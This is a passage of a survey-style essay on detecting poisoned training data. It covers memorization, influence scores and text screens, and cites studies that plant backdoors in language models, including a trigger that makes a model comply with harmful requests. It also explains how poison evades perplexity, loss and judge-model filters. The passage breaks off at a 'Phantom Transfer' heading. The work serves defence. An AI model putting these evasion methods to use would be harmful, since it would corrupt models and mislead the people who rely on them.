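"Does Learning Require Memorization?" (Feldman, 2020) treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of a few common subpopulations and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose a dataset of n photographs contains a single kiwi. If the network can't generalize from sparrows and gulls to kiwis, it will classify kiwis correctly only by memorizing that one photograph. If kiwis make up about one in n future photographs, memorizing it lowers the error rate by about 1/n. If they are far rarer, memorizing it barely changes the error rate.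 One photograph isn't enough to determine how rare kiwis are.

One kiwi hardly matters, but a long-tailed dataset contains thousands of such singletons. Feldman proved that, on average,

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once. As an example, he takes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and τ is about 0.47/n. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable one, which is about 15% with ten classes. By the same formula, a screen that discarded 5% of this dataset, all of it singletons, could add up to 2.4 points.

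The same argument applies to wrong labels. If the kiwi's label is wrong, no other example in the data reveals the error, so a network that generally treats labels as correct should memorize this one too. A mislabelled sparrow is different, because hundreds of other sparrows show what the label should be. Likewise, a screen can check a poisoned example in a crowded region against its neighbours, but an isolated one looks just like a useful rare example.

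Feldman's model is abstract, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization helps a model handle combinations of rare features as well as the rare cases themselves.

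### What removing memorized examples costs

Feldman defines the memorization score of a training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) as

mem(i) = P(model trained on all the data labels xᵢ as yᵢ) − P(model trained without example i labels xᵢ as yᵢ).

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score near 0 means the network can learn the label from the other examples alone, and a score near 1 means it gets the label right only if it was trained on the example. Researchers also call this score self-influence, as in *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization.

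Measuring the score directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, 2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual but correct pictures and mislabelled or meaningless ones.

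On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled.

Removing memorized training images mainly hurt accuracy on a small share of the test images. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image strongly affected a test image of the same class. Removing the training images in those pairs reduced overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from one series, so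 some of the effect reflects how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those were similar pictures from different sources.

In a side experiment, Feldman and Zhang saved time by keeping the features of a network trained on all the data and retraining only its last layer on each subset. Only 38 training images then scored above 0.25 for memorization, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The trained network had already moved the memorized images close to others of their class, as happened with Shafahi's poisoned frog, so a screen that used its learned features would classify them as typical.

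### Training on typical images or on outliers

*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) directly compares the value of typical and unusual examples. The researchers ranked training images by how much each had to be altered before a network changed its answer, and counted those that needed little alteration as outliers. People shown the images largely agreed with the ranking. The researchers then trained networks on slices of 5,000 images from different parts of the ranking.

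For handwritten digits, training on the most extreme outliers gave the highest accuracy, nearly 99%. For CIFAR-10, the best slice of the data started at the 60th percentile, on the typical side of the middle, and gave 77% accuracy. With fewer than about 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the most typical ones produced a better network than the outliers, but with more images the outliers did better. For pictures of clothing, the outliers became the better choice at about 10,000 images. A defender with plenty of data may therefore lose more by discarding outliers than by discarding ordinary examples.

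About 10% of the 5,000 most extreme outliers met the researchers' criteria for exceptions that a network has to memorize, a group that includes mislabelled and ambiguous images. A screen that discarded all 5,000 would remove about nine other images for each of these exceptions. Networks trained only on typical images learned faster and were somewhat harder to fool with small alterations, but they lost accuracy, almost entirely on unusual test images.

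### Anomalies that seem to have no influence

An unusual example may also have little effect of any kind. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) tested whether influence scores can find accidental errors in training data, but did not test deliberate poison. They estimated influence with TracIn, which tracks how each training example's gradient changes the loss on other examples during training. They then compared four ways of turning these estimates into one score per example.

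Self-influence worked best for randomly mislabelled examples, but did worse when there were few of them or when only one class was affected. None of the four scores reliably found anomalies. In one test, the researchers added pictures of clothing to a set of handwritten digits and gave them all the same existing digit label. The network learned to give the clothing that label every time, but the influence scores didn't separate it from the clean digits. The scores also failed to detect images with artificial stripes or changed brightness.

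Results were more mixed for rare classes in tabular data. Their examples caused larger updates than clean ones on average, but the scores found them only in a dataset with two classes. In one of the other datasets, self-influence identified every rare example after the first pass through the data, but summing the scores over all ten passes hid them.

Myrtakis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which anomalies barely changed a model's accuracy, but they ask whether that also means low influence. An experiment in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) suggests that it doesn't. The experiment added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them classified every new zero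 as an airplane. The added images determined how the network treated zeros, but TracIn, a method for estimating the influence of training examples, ranked most of them below ordinary photographs.

So an anomaly in the training data can do no harm on ordinary test data but still determine the model's output on inputs that resemble it. A backdoor works the same way, with the trigger in place of the handwritten zero.

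### Correcting the estimates

TracIn missed the zeros because their loss was low. Gradient-based influence estimates multiply by the length of each training example's gradient, which is small when the network already fits the example well. This is another case of masking. A cluster of similar examples is easy to fit, so each member soon has a tiny gradient and appears unimportant. Clean but difficult photographs keep large gradients and rank highest.

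Hammoudeh and Lowd correct this by dividing every gradient by its length. If g(z) is the gradient of training example z, and g(t) is the gradient of a test input t with the label the model gives it, their score is, up to a constant,

influence of z on t = Σ η · [g(z) · g(t)] / [‖g(z)‖ ‖g(t)‖].

The sum runs over copies of the model saved during training, and η is the step size at each one. Only the direction of the gradients now matters. A ranking-quality score of 1 means that every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. For the zeros, the best existing method scored 0.31, and the correction raised this to 0.98.

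The score applies to one test input at a time, so the defender needs a list of inputs that an attacker might target. For each one, the method counts the training examples whose influence is extraordinarily high, judged by the median and a robust measure of spread. An attack's target stands out because it has many such examples. The defender then removes the most influential examples, retrains, and repeats until the prediction changes. The defender doesn't have to guess the amount of poison in advance, because the number of examples to discard depends on when the attack stops working.

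The table shows Hammoudeh and Lowd's results when they gave the removal step a known target. The times are for scoring all the training data against one test input on a graphics processor that was already old in 2022.

| Attack | Success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Time per test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 43 minutes |
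| Backdoor in images | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | 2.6 hours |
| Targeted attack on film reviews | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | 7.7 hours |
| Targeted attack on images, correct labels | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 6.7 hours |

Removal continues until the attack on the chosen target fails, so the attack failed every time. The low clean-data losses are more impressive. By comparison, the nearest-neighbour screen of Peri and colleagues discarded about 4% of the clean images to stop the attack in the bottom row. The earlier step of finding the target also worked almost perfectly for three of the attacks and fairly well for the fourth.

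Hammoudeh and Lowd tested an adaptive attack by redesigning the correctly labelled image poison to lower its estimated influence as well. The ranking quality fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68. They acknowledge that the method can fail if the attack needs very few examples, if poison makes up about 10% of the data, or if an attacker finds poison that seems no more influential than clean data.

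The amount of computation is a larger obstacle. The method requires a fully trained model, several saved copies of it, and a gradient for every training example at every copy. For the film reviews, scoring several test inputs together reduced the time to 2.5 hours per input, but that model had only 125 million parameters and was trained on about 67,000 examples.

### Looking for outliers among the gradients

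In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a method that takes much less computation and needs no list of targets. Most of the computation in the influence formula goes into inverting the loss function's curvature matrix (the Hessian). But that matrix is the same for every training example, as is the gradient on the evaluation data, so the examples' influence differs only because their own gradients differ. Chhabra's group also reasons that a trained model benefits from most of its data, so harmful examples are a minority. They therefore run an ordinary outlier detector on the gradients and discard the examples it flags.

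On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images labeled by human annotators, the main version of the method took about 2 seconds once the network had been trained, compared with 23 to 31 seconds for two methods that approximate the Hessian. Discarding the images with the longest gradients took under 1 second. In the hardest version of the dataset, where 40% of the labels were wrong, discarding the 5% of images with the longest gradients raised accuracy from 82.3% to 84.2%. The best competing method reached 83.7%.

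A small artificial test shows that better detection doesn't always give a better model. The test had 250 points, 20 of them with flipped labels. Two detectors based on gradient length correctly classified 98% of the points as clean or mislabelled, but retraining on the points they kept lowered test accuracy from 90% to 87%. A third detector, which looks for gradients that are easy to isolate from the rest, classified 96% correctly, and retraining on the points it kept raised test accuracy to 96%. Most competing methods classified 82% correctly, less than the 92% a defender would get by calling every point clean.

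Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on wrong labels but not on poison, and its central idea, that unusual gradients indicate harmful examples, is a hypothesis. An unusual gradient can also belong to a rare but harmless example, such as the only kiwi in the dataset. A detector that discards examples with long gradients also has the bias that Hammoudeh and Lowd set out to remove. That bias helps it catch scattered labelling errors, which the network struggles to fit, but it will miss a coordinated group of poisoned examples that the network fits easily, because their gradients will be short.

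### Who pays for false positives

A screen that discards rare examples does the most harm to the people those examples represent. Feldman and Zhang argue that any technique that limits memorization will disproportionately affect under-represented groups, though they didn't measure this for groups of people. Feldman cites results consistent with this, in which differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model, reduced accuracy more for less well-represented groups. Carlini's group used the same kind of training to find rare styles within a class, one of which consisted of every handwritten 1 with a serif in the training set. A digit reader that never learned this style would misread 1s from people who write that way, but its overall accuracy would barely change.

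Web text provides direct evidence that filtering can affect groups of people unequally, although the filter studied was cruder than an anomaly score. C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, excludes every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used an automatic classifier to estimate the dialect of each page. The filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% in White-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities.

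An overall false-positive rate can hide differences like these. Suppose a group writes 1% of a dataset, and a screen wrongly discards 45% of its text and 4.6% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 5%, which looks ordinary. Tightening the threshold will probably remove a larger additional share of the group's text than of anyone else's, because more of the group's text already lies near the cutoff. A defender who wants to know how much harm the screen does has to measure the false-positive rate and the final model's accuracy separately for each group.

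A separate threshold for each group would spread the losses more evenly, if the defender knows which examples belong to which group. But an attacker could then protect poisoned examples by making them imitate one group. If 250 poisoned examples imitate a group with 1,000 clean ones, a screen that may discard only 5% of each group can remove at most 62 of the poisoned examples.

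## Screening the text that language models learn from

A language model learns from text in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast number of documents, mostly web pages. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of instructions with good responses, and often pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. An attacker can poison any of these stages. Screens for pretraining data have to be fast because they run on every document, while a fine-tuning dataset is small enough to screen with scores that take longer to compute.

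### Five scores for text

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of N tokens w₁, …, w_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Discarding texts with high perplexity works only if poison reads less naturally than clean text, which is true of garbled text but not of a fluent lie. Very low perplexity can also be a warning sign, because ordinary text is rarely that predictable. Since the score is an average, a short piece of poison in a long document can leave it almost unchanged. If 50 of the 1,000 tokens on a page with a perplexity of 20 are replaced by a comment with a perplexity of 200, the page's perplexity rises only to about 22.

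Training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, but the model that computes it has trained on the suspect data. In fine-tuning, the loss usually covers only the response. Discarding examples with high loss assumes that poison is harder to learn than clean data, so the result depends on when in training the defender measures the loss.

Embedding distance uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The defender can then measure distances to a class centre or to neighbours, as with emails. This method relies on poison having an unusual subject or style, but a text that recommends the wrong medicine may lie very close to one that recommends the right medicine.

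Word frequency compares the new data with a reference set. A simple score for a phrase is

log(share of new documents containing it ÷ share of reference documents containing it).

Comparing phrase frequencies in the training data with those in a reference set tests the documents as a group, so it can reveal a repeated trigger even when each document looks normal. The test assumes that the poisoned examples share some wording and that the reference set is clean and otherwise similar to the training data. A film released after the defender collected the reference set would produce the same jump in frequency as a trigger.

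The remaining option is to have another language model judge whether each example is suitable for training. The criteria come from the defender's instructions, so poison in the dataset can't change them. But this method relies on the harm being visible in a single example, and some attacks use text with no apparent connection to the behaviour it teaches.

### Loss filtering in 2023

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested loss filtering on an attack that made models treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, with 100 poisoned examples spread over five of them. For the strongest version of the attack, they took texts that mentioned the name often and that another model judged very negative, and labelled them positive.

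The poisoned models misclassified 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond on tasks that were not in the training data. When every poisoned example had a correct label, they misclassified 55.6%. Accuracy on other texts did not change.

The filter used a model trained for two passes through the data. Discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the model misclassified 35.2% of the James Bond texts, and its general accuracy fell by 3%.

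The result depended heavily on how long the model had been trained. With a model that had made six passes over the data, the defender would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half the poison, slightly more than by discarding examples at random. The model had already learned the poisoned examples, so its loss on them was low. With a model that had not been fine-tuned, the figure was 22.4%.

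The filter was also well suited to this attack. Wan and colleagues had chosen poisoned examples that a model would predict poorly, because such examples change a model most, and these also have a high loss. An attacker who expected the filter could choose examples with a lower loss.

Another defence was to stop training early, since the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones. After two passes over the data instead of ten, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, but accuracy was 4.5% lower.

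### How little poison is enough

In the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in every model, but those documents would have been easy to find. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict random tokens, so the perplexity of the random part would be around 200,000 or higher. A perplexity screen would probably have caught nearly all of these documents, but the researchers did not test one. The study shows how few poisoned documents an attacker needs if nobody removes them, but it doesn't show that they can evade screening.

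They chose gibberish because its effect is easy to measure during pretraining. Two further experiments used more readable poison. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attacks' success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

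It is less clear how long such backdoors last. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

### A hundred million documents

Suppose a pretraining set contains 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a screen catches 99% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned.

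Reviewing the flagged documents by hand is impractical. At three minutes per document, it would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. That person would come across a poisoned document only once every five weeks, on average, and would still have to recognise it.

Deleting everything the screen flags could work much better. The developer loses 1% of the data, and two or three poisoned documents remain. The gibberish attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so even a detection rate of 60% would have stopped it. Losing the million documents matters mainly if they come disproportionately from people who write in unusual ways.

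All this depends on the screen keeping its detection rate when attackers adapt to it. An attacker who keeps using the same kind of poison would have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past the screen. But if the attacker can rewrite the poison so that the screen flags it no more often than clean text, planting just 250 documents would leave 247 or 248 in the training data.

### Poison that is more predictable than clean text

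Several recent studies have tested screens on poisoned examples that have no obvious oddities. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who exploit benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Developers like training data that raises their models' scores, so an attacker can offer a dataset that raises scores and also plants a backdoor.

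The researchers tried this on multiple-choice questions, on classifying the sentiment of tweets, and on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. The trigger was either a change in the format of the answer options or a topic, such as any tweet about AI. Poisoned examples made up 2% to 10% of the data. In all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, the benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked at least 82% of the time, although the researchers ran each combination only once.

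They then scored the inputs with an older language model, GPT-2, and set the threshold to discard at most 5% of the clean examples.

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poison | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Harmless requests | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

The poison was more predictable than the clean data on every task, so the screen mostly discarded clean examples.

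Loss filtering did even worse. As in the 2023 experiment, Wu and colleagues used a model that had made two passes through the data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but loss filtering scored 0.029 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 on the other two tasks, probably because these models had learned the poison after two passes, whereas the 2023 model had not.

An AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1, because it means that every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. Discarding the examples with the lowest loss would have removed the poison almost perfectly, and the researchers suggest that filtering this way may help. But the same rule would have kept most of the poison in the 2023 experiment, and a defender doesn't know in advance which kind of attack to expect. Discarding the examples with the highest loss as well would cover both cases, but it would remove more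 clean data, and an attacker could evade it by crafting poisoned examples with intermediate loss.

Results were similar for preference data. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of responses. They added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the labels, so that the worse response counted as better. When they chose pairs at random, they had to poison 4% to 5% of the data to produce harmful answers. When they chose the pairs on which a cleanly trained model most strongly preferred the better response, about 0.5% was enough, or 212 pairs out of 42,537.

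Screening methods borrowed from image classification mostly failed, even when 5% of the pairs were poisoned. Neither spectral signatures nor gradient clustering separated the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. Discarding the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Discarding the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the specially chosen pairs but did poorly against pairs chosen at random or by their gradients.

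Poisoning preference data does not always work well. The attack by Wu and colleagues succeeded at most 30% of the time when they tried it with DPO. Without a trigger, the attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues required poisoning about 25% of the data, which they consider impractical.

### Ordinary questions as poison

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attacker who wants to recover other people's contributions to the training data. The attacker submits ordinary mathematics questions with answers, along with exchanges in which someone asks for a question on a certain topic and receives one. These exchanges teach the model to produce questions on request, and some of the questions it produces are ones other users contributed. With 50 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poison.

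No single poisoned example contains anything false, harmful or off topic. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, most configurations of the anomaly detectors flagged only clean examples. The best configuration screened only the responses, using a detector that learns a few vectors to describe normal text. It caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Its F1 score, which is twice the product of these two numbers divided by their sum, was 0.378 out of a possible 1.

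A language model acting as judge did no better than chance. It assessed each example separately for relevance, safety, privacy and other qualities, and flagged 4.1% of the poisoned examples. The reported figures imply that it also flagged about 4.6% of the clean ones. A poisoned example can be an ordinary request for an algebra problem, which looks harmless when read on its own.

### Looking for what poisoned examples share

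*TraceGuard*, the 2026 filter for paired images and text, is based on the idea that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. They therefore probably share a phrase or a wrong association. An attacker can make each pair look plausible, but removing the shared pattern should weaken the attack.

The filter therefore compares examples with one another. Suppose an attacker labels photographs of red cars "fire engine". For each image, the filter finds the ten most similar images and measures how well its caption matches theirs:

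S(i) = (1/10) Σ e(yᵢ) · e(yⱼ), summed over the ten neighbours j,

where e(y) is the embedding of caption y. A poisoned car gets a low score because the captions of similar images mostly mention cars. The filter makes the same comparison in the other direction, from similar captions to their images. Four further measurements look for mismatches between the two sets of neighbours, phrases that recur across the dataset, and phrases whose deletion makes a caption fit better. In this example, deleting "fire engine" would help.

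The filter uses the measurements to rank the examples in five ways, then counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It looks for a cutoff that separates examples with high counts from the rest, and adjusts the selection using shared phrases or sharp drops in the measurements. The defender doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned. The embeddings come from a model already trained on other data.

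The table compares its average results with those of the text screens described above. The false-positive rates for the crowdsourced data are calculated from the reported figures.

| Data | Screen | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style training data, three tasks | High perplexity | 0% to 2.8% | at most 5% |
| Crowdsourced mathematics | Best anomaly detector | 38.8% | about 1.3% |
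| Crowdsourced mathematics | Language model as judge | 4.1% | about 4.6% |
| Image–text pairs, 19 attacks | *TraceGuard* | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The bottom row is not directly comparable with the others. Its data include images, which give the filter a second source of information about each caption. The 19 attack configurations also came from earlier publications, so their designers had not adapted them to this filter. On the same attacks, the existing filter with the highest detection rate removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean pairs.

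A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. In one case the filter removed 91.3% of the poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all of them lowered the success rate to 1.6%, so the few that the filter missed were enough to keep the attack working. But in 13 of the 19 configurations, the attack had almost no effect after filtering.

The researchers separately tested attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked and varied their wording, their images or both. For one attack, the detection rate fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any defence also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. The design was meant to impose this trade-off. Another attacker did better with just two alternative phrasings, which cut the detection rate to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

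The filter also missed the poisoned examples at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%. Those rates are far above the 0.00025% in the example of 100 million documents. On datasets with no poison, the filter discarded 5% to 10% of the examples, and 20% when the data came from mixed sources. Some loss is unavoidable because the filter removes a minimum amount of data when it finds no clear cutoff.

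Another way to look for effects rather than odd wording is to measure how much each example influences the model. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) fine-tuned a summarization model on the suspect data, picked out the most influential examples, and checked them for signs of poisoning, such as a gloomy summary of a cheerful article. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. Adjusting the model to undo the effect of the flagged examples recovered 85.3% of its original behaviour on average, or 78% to 82% against attackers who adapted to the defence.

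The tests used datasets in which 2.5% to 50% of the examples were poisoned. The checks depend on the attacker's goal, so a defender has to guess what kind of damage to look for. Computing the influence scores for a 400-million-parameter model took less than an hour on one graphics processor. This computation is feasible for fine-tuning data but not for a large pretraining run.

### What ordinary quality filters let through

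Developers already filter web text before pretraining, mainly to remove spam and junk. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked how much poison would survive this filtering if an attacker posted it automatically in the comment sections of websites. They simulated the attack by replacing comments in saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and then ran the pages through the filters behind an open dataset called Dolma 3.

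| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| Rules on web address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The last three stages removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the pages with their original comments, so the planted comments made little difference to whether a page was removed. The filters score whole documents, and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words.

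That 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a dataset, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiments, in which most of each document was poison. A page with one short poisoned comment may affect a model much less.

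The researchers trained models on text containing comments that promoted one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Without these comments, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when the comments made up 0.001% of the training text, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the shift to at most about three percentage points, and smaller models kept more of it. Fine-tuning therefore protected the larger models better than the filters did, at least against this mild kind of persuasion.

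Some developers rewrite training data with a language model to improve it, and this can also remove some of the poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the false or slanted claims. Wu and colleagues found that rare words and invisible characters used as triggers almost never survived rewriting, but a topic used as a trigger survived in more than 99% of examples. This is because a faithful rewrite has to keep the topic.

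### What official guidance recommends

According to the US National Security Agency (NSA), agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the joint guidance of May 2025. It includes anomaly detection as one measure among many. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) lists its three main concerns as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (natural changes in data over time). The guidance sets out ten steps, and the list in ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* begins with verifying the sources of data. CISA encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow the guidance.

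NIST also stresses where data comes from. According to Tech Newsday's *NIST issues cybersecurity guide for AI developers*, an earlier NIST report advised combining data sanitization with cryptographic proof of the data's origin and integrity. The agency's Cyber AI Profile extends organisations' supplier checks to the origin and integrity of data, according to the National Law Review. NIST is developing more detailed security controls, but the part on predictive AI was still a draft outline in January 2026 (NIST, 2026).

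Checks on origin and integrity can stop attacks that no typicality score would detect. If a dataset's publisher records a cryptographic fingerprint of every image, a developer can tell when someone has bought an expired domain and replaced the images. But a fingerprint doesn't help against a planted comment already on the page when the crawler saved it, and a trusted website can carry comments from anyone. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what visitors have added.

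## Poison in ordinary-looking text

The poisoned examples in the 2023 instruction-tuning attack mentioned James Bond, so a defender who noticed the model's odd outputs about him could have found them with a text search. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already described poisoned film reviews that share no words with the phrase they target, so a search for that phrase would miss them. The method starts with negative sentences about the target, labelled positive, and replaces words until none of the target phrase remains. It chooses each replacement by estimating its effect on a model trained on the result.

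Fifty of these reviews in a training set of about 67,000 examples made a classifier label 49% of negative sentences about the film *No Time to Die* as positive. With fifty reviews that named the film, the rate was 100%, so leaving out the name roughly halved the effect. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The concealed reviews read badly (one contains the words "j flows brilliantly"), which should have made them easier to find by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers ranked 6,970 training examples by their perplexity under GPT-2, highest first. A defender who read the first 622 would have found 18 of the 50 poisoned reviews, compared with four or five in a random selection of that size. Many of the 604 clean examples in that group were convoluted sentences by film critics.

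A second screen ranked training examples by their distance, in the model's learned features, from the test sentences the poisoned model got wrong. Finding 42 of the 50 poisoned examples this way required checking 1,555 examples, or 22% of the data. The defender must also already know which phrase the attacker chose.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one language model, the teacher, a preference such as a love of owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When the teacher preferred owls, the student often named owls as its favourite animal. The work has since appeared in *Nature*, according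 to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short argument for why a shared starting point helps. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from. Giving the teacher its preference moves its weights a small distance ε in some direction Δ, a vector of length 1. If a training step moves the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

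‖δ − εΔ‖² − ε² = ‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

A small enough step therefore brings the student closer to the teacher whenever δ · Δ is positive. To see why it would be positive, suppose that training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs on the number prompts. Let J be the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJΔ, so a training step of size η is δ = ηεJᵀJΔ, and

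δ · Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖².

This can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, their outputs differ for many other reasons, and the argument no longer rules out a negative value.

The derivation is a simplification. Real students learn from sampled text over many steps, and in most experiments the teacher's preference comes from a hidden instruction, with no change to its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that such an instruction acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector.

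Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, which suggested that an attacker would need to know the victim's base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later found that transfer can occur without a shared starting point but is usually much weaker. In small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same starting model as the teacher ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any control. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, although the largest single increase was 61 points.

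Rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers also mostly suppresses subliminal learning, according to Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

The effect of poisoned data also depends on how the model is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student whose weights could all be adjusted freely named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student whose training allowed only a very restricted kind of change. As with the poisoned spam filters of 2018, restricting the model helped the attacker. A screen that examines only the data can't account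 for how the developer will train the model.

Testing the examples as a group may still detect a preference hidden in the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In the Pythia models, this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, which means that number frequencies carried much of the preference, and a defender could compare those frequencies with an unbiased model's. In the OLMo models, it kept only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling numbers between answers removed most of the effect even though it left the overall frequencies unchanged, so frequencies alone won't always reveal the preference.

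### Phantom Transfer

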